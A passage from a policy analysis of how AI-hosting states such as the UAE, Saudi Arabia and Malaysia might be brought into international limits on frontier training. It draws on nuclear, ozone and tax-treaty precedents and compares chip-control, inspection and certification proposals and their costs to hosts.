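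The exchange of warheads for fuel worked, but the political half of the deal, the Budapest Memorandum, did not. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The Americans insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to fight. The memorandum has no inspectors or penalties. The signatories promised to go to the UN Security Council if Ukraine was attacked with nuclear weapons, but only to consult in other disputes. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested, then launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

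Analysts already disagreed in 1993 about whether Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. In *Foreign Affairs* that summer, John Mearsheimer argued that nothing else, including American promises, would deter Russia. Steven Miller argued in the same issue that trying to keep the weapons would make a clash with Russia more likely. Later events support Mearsheimer's view of the promises. But his proposal also required a bankrupt state to take control of the missiles, maintain them and endure years of isolation, and it's still unclear whether Ukraine could have done so.

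A host state can reasonably conclude that it should seek benefits that arrive before it gives anything up. Ukraine's reactor fuel was as valuable as it seemed, while the assurances depended on what foreign governments would choose to do 20 years later. This matters in the Gulf, where rulers want American protection. In October 2025 Trump signed an executive order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, but any later president could revoke it.

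Giving up frontier training would be less drastic than giving up nuclear weapons, as Ukraine did. A host that stopped training would still have its chips and could start again in days, so it would need weaker guarantees from the other parties, and they would need stronger ones from it. Ukraine's case is a closer match for steps that a host cannot undo, such as shipping its chips abroad or selling control of G42 to Americans.

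Ukraine's leverage also shrank while it bargained, because its warheads needed servicing in Russia and became a danger to Ukraine itself as they aged. Chips lose their value faster, so a host country that wants concessions in return for accepting limits will get the most by negotiating early.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to cut production and use of CFCs. Developing countries that used little got ten more years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. Both were beginning to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of households, and neither thought it should pay to repair damage that rich countries had done.

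The Montreal Protocol made it costly to stay out by restricting trade with non-parties. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. Parties also had to stop buying non-parties' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. In Barrett's simple model, outsiders gain more with each country that joins. The trade ban had the opposite effect, because each new member closed another market to outsiders. South Korea, whose economy depended on exports, joined in early 1992.

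China and India also wanted money. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face in switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. The American government had opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more for when China and India joined. Developing countries also secured a clause stating that their ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined the amended treaty in June 1991 and India a year later.

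In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories over about a decade, in yearly instalments that depended on verified cuts. Every UN member has since joined the protocol, and the parties have ended nearly all production of the gases it first covered.

The most serious known breach occurred in a member country. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists later traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal workshops, and emissions fell again. Measuring stations in other countries had detected the gas in the air, which did not require China's permission.

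The supply of chips would be easier to restrict than that of CFCs, which chemical companies in many countries could make. If the United States belonged to an agreement that cut off chips to non-parties, the agreement would put at least as much pressure on a host as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol put on states that held out. It could also copy Article 4's ban on products from non-parties. If members refused to buy AI services from data centres in countries outside the agreement, a host could lose the inference income that makes its cluster profitable. That would be harsher than banning only large training runs, and members would need to know where each answer was computed.

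A fund for countries that host AI clusters would have to be much larger. China and India joined when the whole fund was worth $80 million a year, or perhaps $200 million in today's money. On the earlier estimate, a cap on the largest runs could cost the host of a single gigawatt up to $1.9 billion a year. Yearly instalments tied to inspections would suit a cap well. Paying for idle chips would be riskier, because countries might build clusters just to be paid for not using them. The Kyoto Protocol's carbon market created a similar incentive. Some refrigerant factories in China and India earned more by destroying a waste gas than by selling refrigerant, and European officials suspected that some of them were making extra gas to destroy.

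The ozone negotiators had two advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI. The first was that chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. There is no substitute for a frontier training run. The second was shared evidence. British scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and aircraft flights in 1987 linked it to chlorine. Governments signed the protocol shortly before that link was firm, so they did not need certainty, but they could all look at the same measurements. No comparable measurements exist for the danger of a future AI model. A breach would also be harder to catch in time, because a forbidden training run can finish in weeks. Scientists took about six years to report the CFC-11 problem, but the ozone layer could withstand the delay.

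### The 15 per cent tax

Under the global minimum tax, other countries can collect the money whether or not a holdout joins. In October 2021, 136 countries agreed that multinational companies with at least €750 million in yearly revenue should pay at least 15 per cent in each country where they earn profits. If such a company earns $1 billion in profit in a country that taxes it at 9 per cent, it pays $90 million there and owes another $60 million. The low-tax country can collect the $60 million itself. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

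The company pays $150 million in any case, so a host that keeps its low rate no longer attracts the company and lets a foreign treasury collect $60 million. For simplicity, the example leaves out an exemption that reduces the bill for companies with many buildings, machines and staff in the host country. A data centre owner would benefit from it.

Ireland, Estonia and Hungary refused to sign the global minimum corporate tax agreement in July 2021 but joined by October. Ireland, which taxed companies at 12.5 per cent, got the others to drop the words "at least" before "15 per cent" to keep the rate from rising later. Hungary won a longer transition, then blocked the EU's version until December 2022 while it was also bargaining over its EU funds.

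The UAE signed the global minimum tax agreement in 2021, when it had no general tax on company profits. It introduced a 9 per cent tax in 2023 and a top-up to 15 per cent for large multinationals from January 2025. Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait adopted 15 per cent taxes from the same date. No one had to pay these governments or threaten them with sanctions. The UAE still competed for companies within the rules, announcing new research tax credits alongside the top-up.

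The minimum tax agreement has held less well among the large countries. In January 2025 Trump declared that it had no force in the United States, and Congress considered a tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. The other G7 countries gave way that June. Under a package adopted in January 2026, other countries no longer collect the top-up tax from American groups on profits earned elsewhere, though a host country can still tax what they earn on its territory. If the UAE scrapped its top-up tax for American companies, only the United States could now collect the difference, under its own, slightly lower minimum. The pressure that brought low-tax countries into the agreement is therefore weaker for the companies that matter most to Gulf data centres.

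A cap that Congress wrote into law would have much the same effect, since it would bind American companies in Abu Dhabi whether or not the UAE signed. The third step of the tax rules reaches companies from countries that have not joined. Members of a training agreement could similarly restrict G42's operations on their own territory, including its New York site, if it trained above the cap at home. G42 has few such operations, so the threat would be weaker than for a typical multinational.

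Ireland could also accept the tax without agreeing that low taxes were wrong, because it only had to accept that some government would collect the money. A host that thinks fears about AI are exaggerated could accept a training limit on the same basis, if its customers were bound anyway. But a host that joined the tax agreement collected the money itself, while a training limit would produce no revenue. A host might therefore see no benefit in signing, even if it would lose nothing by doing so.

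The American exemption points to a greater danger for a cap on training. The 2021 agreement put pressure on small hosts because the largest economies would all apply it, but four years later the United States, the largest of them, won an exception for its own companies. If it won a similar exception from a training cap, most of the legal control over runs in the Gulf would disappear. A host that had signed would then be turning away business that American companies could lawfully take elsewhere.

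## What terms have been proposed to bring host states in?

Most published proposals rely on chips to bring host states in, by letting only governments that accept the rules keep buying them. None of the main designs would pay a host for lost rent, but a host with a 1 GW site would probably still sign any of them if Washington were willing to withhold chips. The design that would do most to limit frontier training offers hosts the least and gives them no vote. No government has adopted any of these designs, so whether hosts would sign is estimated from the earlier cost figures.

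### A treaty that bans large training runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the strictest and most detailed design. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training runs above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

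These limits are very low for a gigawatt site. At the speeds assumed earlier, the completed Stargate UAE would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 24 minutes, and G42's 35,000 approved chips would reach it in about eight hours. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous and training methods keep improving. The ban would therefore stop national laboratories in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh as well as OpenAI.

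A host state could keep its chips, but any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters' locations, serial numbers and cabling, and would update the register every 90 days. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay in place under their existing owners, and inspectors would arrive on the first day. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into larger monitored sites and use them remotely.

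The owner would lose much of its control, though. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. They could slow the links between chips so that the site could run models but not train large ones. If they still could not tell what a site was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The draft also allows for chips that the treaty's governing council could disable remotely.

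Apart from any effect on rent, the treaty would restrict research into better training methods, and inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. Abu Dhabi's AI university and its state laboratory would have to drop some of their work, although the draft exempts research on particular uses such as medicine. The council could also limit the world's annual chip production to a level that allows for replacement and "modest expansion". Under that limit, a campus that has 200 of its planned 5,000 megawatts would probably never be finished.

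The treaty would also limit research into faster AI chips, which would help hosts because their installed chips would lose value more slowly. G42's hardware might then earn money until it wore out, rather than only until newer chips replaced it.

Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" in return for joining, without giving details. They expect most governments to come to fear the technology and join for that reason. The council's members would pay for the inspectorate, so a host would not have to contribute.

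Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to a host that declined to join. They would need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. They could then stop it from renting computing power or using AI models abroad. The next measures are sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans, then sabotage, seizure and military strikes as a last resort. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a country that used them.

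The treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a refusing host could in principle become a target after one medium-sized run. The legal basis for this is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which most international lawyers accept only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. A treaty between two powers also can't remove a third country's protection under the Charter. A small host might still doubt that the law would protect it.

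### Chips for countries that regulate

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met international safety standards. A new agency would write the standards and check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

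Under this agreement, a member would have to regulate developers whose training runs passed a threshold, for which Belfield uses 10²⁶ FLOP. It would require notice of a run and an assessment of its risks, and perhaps, at some later point, approval before the run began. It would also collect reports from data centres and let auditors in. The agreement would not cap or pause training, so a host that joined could still rent out its whole site for frontier training.

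Belfield would introduce the chip controls in stages. Governments would first set up a register of advanced chips, which might need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow. Later chips could prove their location by responding to a signal, since a chip in the wrong country would take slightly longer to respond. Some could stop working unless they regularly received a valid digital certificate. Members would refuse chips to countries outside the scheme only in the last stage.

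The proposal is mainly meant to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers by regulating them lightly, as tax havens attract companies. Belfield recognises that the UAE and Saudi Arabia "could chafe" at limits on their chip imports. He estimates that the largest training run of 2030 will need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would use.

He argues that chip controls would keep working because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations appear so quickly that a country cut off from them soon cannot compete. As with a seized cluster, this is much less true once other countries have accepted a fixed cap, because a host could exceed the cap with chips it already had.

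### Certifying countries

Another proposal relies on trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the oversight of individual companies to their governments. To be certified, a country would need rules that met international standards and a regulator that enforced them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by GovAI, the British research centre behind the report, argues that national rules alone are not enough because harm from AI can cross borders and AI supply chains run through many countries.

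*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes that members refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them. Members could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. A government might have to adopt both rules to be certified, in which case each new member would shrink the market open to non-members, much as the trade ban in the ozone treaty did.

Host states have already faced pressure to meet the standards of two of the organisations on which Trager and his co-authors based the design. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, put the UAE on a list of countries under closer monitoring in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the UAE tightened its enforcement. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which judges foreign regulators by the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization,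 downgraded Malaysia's rating in November 2019. Malaysian airlines could not add flights to the United States until the agency restored the rating almost three years later.

Both governments changed how they regulated an industry because a poor rating lost their companies business. The UAE case also shows the weakness of rating countries. Two months after FATF cleared the UAE, the European Parliament voted against taking it off the EU's own list because it doubted the UAE's enforcement. A government can pass the right laws and apply them loosely, so a certifier that looks mainly at laws and regulators could miss a forbidden training run.

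The threat to trade would affect some hosts much more than others. Electrical and electronic goods make up about two fifths of Malaysia's exports, and many of the companies that make them use AI or soon will. Saudi Arabia mainly exports oil, and few importers would refuse it because an oil company had used AI to decide where to drill. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a host could put a cluster under its defence ministry and claim that the rules did not apply.

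Small regulators might struggle with the standards. The United Nations University recommends that governments recognise each other's core safety standards and adopt existing technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, so that countries with limited capacity don't have to write complicated rules of their own. That would make certification cheaper for Malaysia, which has no AI regulator comparable to the EU's.

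### Would a host with one gigawatt sign?

Suppose that Abu Dhabi has a gigawatt running and has paid for the chips. It would probably still sign on to the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, though it could lose up to $8.2 billion of the site's $13 billion in yearly rent, the earlier estimate for a pause on training and research. At least a third of the site's use would remain, worth about $4.4 billion at today's rents. If Abu Dhabi refused, it would lose its supply of new chips and its American tenants, because US law would bind them. To come out ahead, it would need customers outside the coalition who paid more than $4.4 billion a year, and it would still face the threat of sanctions or an attack.

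An Emirati government could still lobby hard in Washington against the ban and then sign it the day it took effect, as it could with any worldwide limit that costs it rent.

The calculation is different for a host that has not yet bought its chips. A new one-gigawatt cluster that could rent out only a third of its computing time would earn $4.4 billion a year against costs of $8.5 billion. Unless inference made up the difference, Saudi Arabia would do better to sign the treaty and shelve most of Humain's plans, which is probably what the treaty's supporters would want.

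The Secure Chips Agreement is much easier for a host to accept. Its duties resemble those of a registry, which costs a host almost no rent, and G42 already gives American officials a view of its chips. At the earlier estimate of $4.5 billion a year per gigawatt after costs, access to chips for the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus could be worth about $22 billion a year. But the United States already allows chip sales to the UAE under looser conditions, so Belfield's offer gives Abu Dhabi a reason to sign only if Washington first threatens to withdraw the access it granted in July 2026.

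| Design | What the host must do | What it gets | If it refuses | Likely choice with a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban (Scher and colleagues) | Stop runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; admit American and Chinese inspectors; restrict research | Keeps monitored chips and can buy more, within production limits | No chips; sanctions; possibly force | Signs reluctantly |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Regulate large runs; track chips; admit auditors | The newest chips; help with skills and infrastructure | No new advanced chips until it complies | Signs if Washington would otherwise withhold chips |
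| Certification (Trager) | Enforce international standards | Access to members' markets, and possibly chips | Import bans, and possibly no chips | Signs; Malaysia has the most to lose by refusing |

The last column assumes that the main suppliers and buyers enforce the rules. Certification depends most on their enforcement, because its main penalty is limited by the size of its members' markets. The United States has opposed global governance of AI, and if only the EU and a few others took part, a Gulf host could ignore certification and lose little.

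### Keeping inference and giving up training

A more modest bargain would let a host run any model it liked but make its site physically unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how engineers could do this with existing technology. Chips would keep fast links within groups of, say, 128 but have only slow links outside them, which would provide enough bandwidth for inference but too little for ordinary training.

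This method would suit a Gulf host. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so a government could keep its workloads private. The racks planned for Stargate UAE link 72 chips each, which fits the scheme. The site would keep nearly all its inference income. A host that later broke the agreement would have to recable its halls, which would give other countries months to respond.

Belfield proposes a similar compromise for exports. Suppliers could sell chips with built-in network limits to countries that do not qualify for ordinary chips, so a host that refused to regulate training could still build an inference industry.

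The slow links would not block all training, because reinforcement learning and the spread-out training methods described earlier need less traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart identify such advances in distributed training as a core difficulty for verification, and estimate that most methods of checking compliance need years of further development. Bandwidth limits would still make a forbidden run slower and less efficient, which may be enough when the other parties only need time to react.

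### Hosts without a vote

Of the three designs, only the training ban would certainly need China, and it would give the United States and China control of nearly all decisions. They would be the governing council's only members at first, and any treaty amendment they agreed on would bind everyone. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The head of the technical body could also change the FLOP limits alone for 30 days if delay posed a security risk.

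A host might reasonably object that it was handing control of a $44 billion site to two foreign governments. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly and reflects where the power lies, and that it could admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development" and invite others to its discussions. They also compare it to the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that comparison weakens their case, because the board has 35 members and the agency's member states elect 22 of them. Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it is unequal too, but most of them had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas the hosts that matter for AI would already own the clusters.

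Short-notice inspections would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, which gives hosts some protection. The United States could, for example, block a Chinese request to search a G42 data hall. That might reassure the UAE, but China might see it as a reason to keep clusters out of the Gulf.

Under the draft, a member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then either ship its clusters abroad and hand them to the council or permanently disable them. For a gigawatt site, that could mean giving up about $30 billion of hardware. The draft includes no compensation, whereas the 2009 nuclear agreement obliges the United States to pay the UAE market value for anything it takes back. A host with no vote and no affordable way out has to trust that the rules will not change against it. Compensation on leaving, or a promise that no limit would bind hosts before it bound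 American and Chinese companies at home, would answer much of this objection, and either would be a small concession for the two powers.

Scher and colleagues also mention that the United States and China could place key clusters in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. This would make those hosts important, since they would hold clusters that both powers wanted back, and they would also earn rent. The UAE has the land and electricity, but it relies on American air defences, so Beijing might not trust it to seize an American cluster. Iranian missiles could also destroy a cluster there before any government decided to seize it.

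Few proposals from 2026 give hosts a formal role in limiting training. Finke treats countries with weak AI industries as outsiders to guard against. The United States brought the UAE, Qatar and India into Pax Silica, but that group has no training limit. In an older proposal from Belfield that comes closer, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in one joint project. Membership tiers would depend on what each country contributed, as in the F-35 fighter programme. He suggests that Canada, France and Scandinavia could contribute cheap and plentiful electricity, which would give Norway a role because of what it can host. His list of allies covers liberal democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, but not the Gulf states, India or Malaysia.

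### Promises about chips

A host that gives up frontier training needs to know that it will keep receiving chips, and none of the three designs guarantees this. Under the training ban treaty, members would by default allow chip sales to each other, but the technical body would have to approve each transfer, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. The UAE now depends only on Washington for Nvidia's chips, whereas under the treaty Beijing could also block a delivery.

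Remote shutdown may be less of a threat to a host than it appears, because the council could disable a site's chips only if both powers agreed. Neither could do it on its own in a dispute with Abu Dhabi. Still, a government that regards dependence on foreign models as being held hostage would probably see foreign control over its chips the same way. The host could ask for chips that needed its approval as well as the council's to shut down, but then a host that broke the rules could refuse.

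Staged deliveries would be more practical. The supplier could release a batch of chips after each successful inspection, so that neither side risked much at a time. Ukraine and Russia exchanged warheads for reactor fuel in this way. The approach would suit the UAE well because most of its chips have yet to arrive. It would work less well once a host had nearly all the chips it wanted and the supplier could offer only replacements.

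The Secure Chips Agreement is the proposal most vulnerable to hosts buying chips from another supplier. Belfield expects its agency to consist of American allies without China, so a host that disliked the conditions could turn to Huawei. He argues that China is years, "if not decades", from making advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Huawei's small output supports him for now, though that may change as it expands. The training ban avoids this problem if China, the obvious rival supplier, signs and enforces it. Certification would also work if a host changed suppliers, because members would judge the host's regulation and refuse its goods if it fell short, whichever company had made its chips.

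Supplier states could also avoid the problem by keeping clusters out of new host countries. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI computing through export controls means a verification system needs the cooperation of fewer governments. Trump's threatened tax on American data centres abroad would also tend to concentrate computing, though he did not justify it that way. Under this approach, hosts would lose their planned clusters and get nothing in return. It is also late for Malaysia, which already has 473 megawatts running at one site, and it would give the excluded countries a strong reason to buy from China.

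### Paying hosts without encouraging them to build

A fund that compensated owners of idle chips would cover their losses from a pause, but it would also reward countries for having more chips. Full compensation could reach $8.2 billion a year for each gigawatt of capacity. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, but leaving it idle would save about $0.6 billion in electricity. Its owner could therefore spend $7.9 billion a year, collect $8.2 billion and never switch the machines on. At that price, governments would have a reason to build data centres just for the compensation.

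Compensation for a cap on the largest runs would be less dangerous. It would come to at most $1.9 billion per gigawatt, far less than a site costs, so nobody would build for the payment alone. It would still make new sites more attractive, because a site that lost 15 per cent of its use would earn about $4.4 billion a year after costs with compensation and about $2.6 billion without it.

The UAE has learned from the oil market how much a baseline matters. In July 2021 it held up a production deal between OPEC and its partners because the deal based its quota on 2018 output, although the country had since spent heavily on new capacity. It agreed after the others raised its baseline from about 3.2 to 3.5 million barrels a day. If payments or permitted chips depended on the size of a country's clusters, the UAE would have a strong reason to build more before negotiating.

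Scher and colleagues avoid most of this by limiting production and offering no money for idle chips, although they suggest that governments buy chips from small owners or subsidise their electricity. Belfield would reward compliant countries with more advanced chips, which would increase the number of countries able to carry out a frontier run if they later left the agreement. The NPT similarly promises its members peaceful nuclear technology, and North Korea used what it had learnt as a member to build a bomb. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would make a departing country give up its clusters.

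Suppliers could offer hosts a reward that does not grow with their clusters. Belfield's proposed agency would help members with skills and computing infrastructure, and Scher and colleagues suggest pooling resources so that countries can use advanced AI without building it. A fixed amount of access to the best permitted models would be worth as much to a host with one site as to a host with five. Such access would appeal more to governments that mainly want to use the technology than to Abu Dhabi, which wants to own it.

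If the parties paid for clusters, they could count only those that existed on a fixed date. A date in late 2026 would favour Malaysia and leave the UAE with almost nothing, though the UAE's plans worry the main powers more. A date in 2028 would give every host two years to install as much as it could. The parties could instead count chips that the United States had already licensed, whether or not they had arrived. G42 would then get credit for its 35,000 chips, and no country could raise its total without an American licence.
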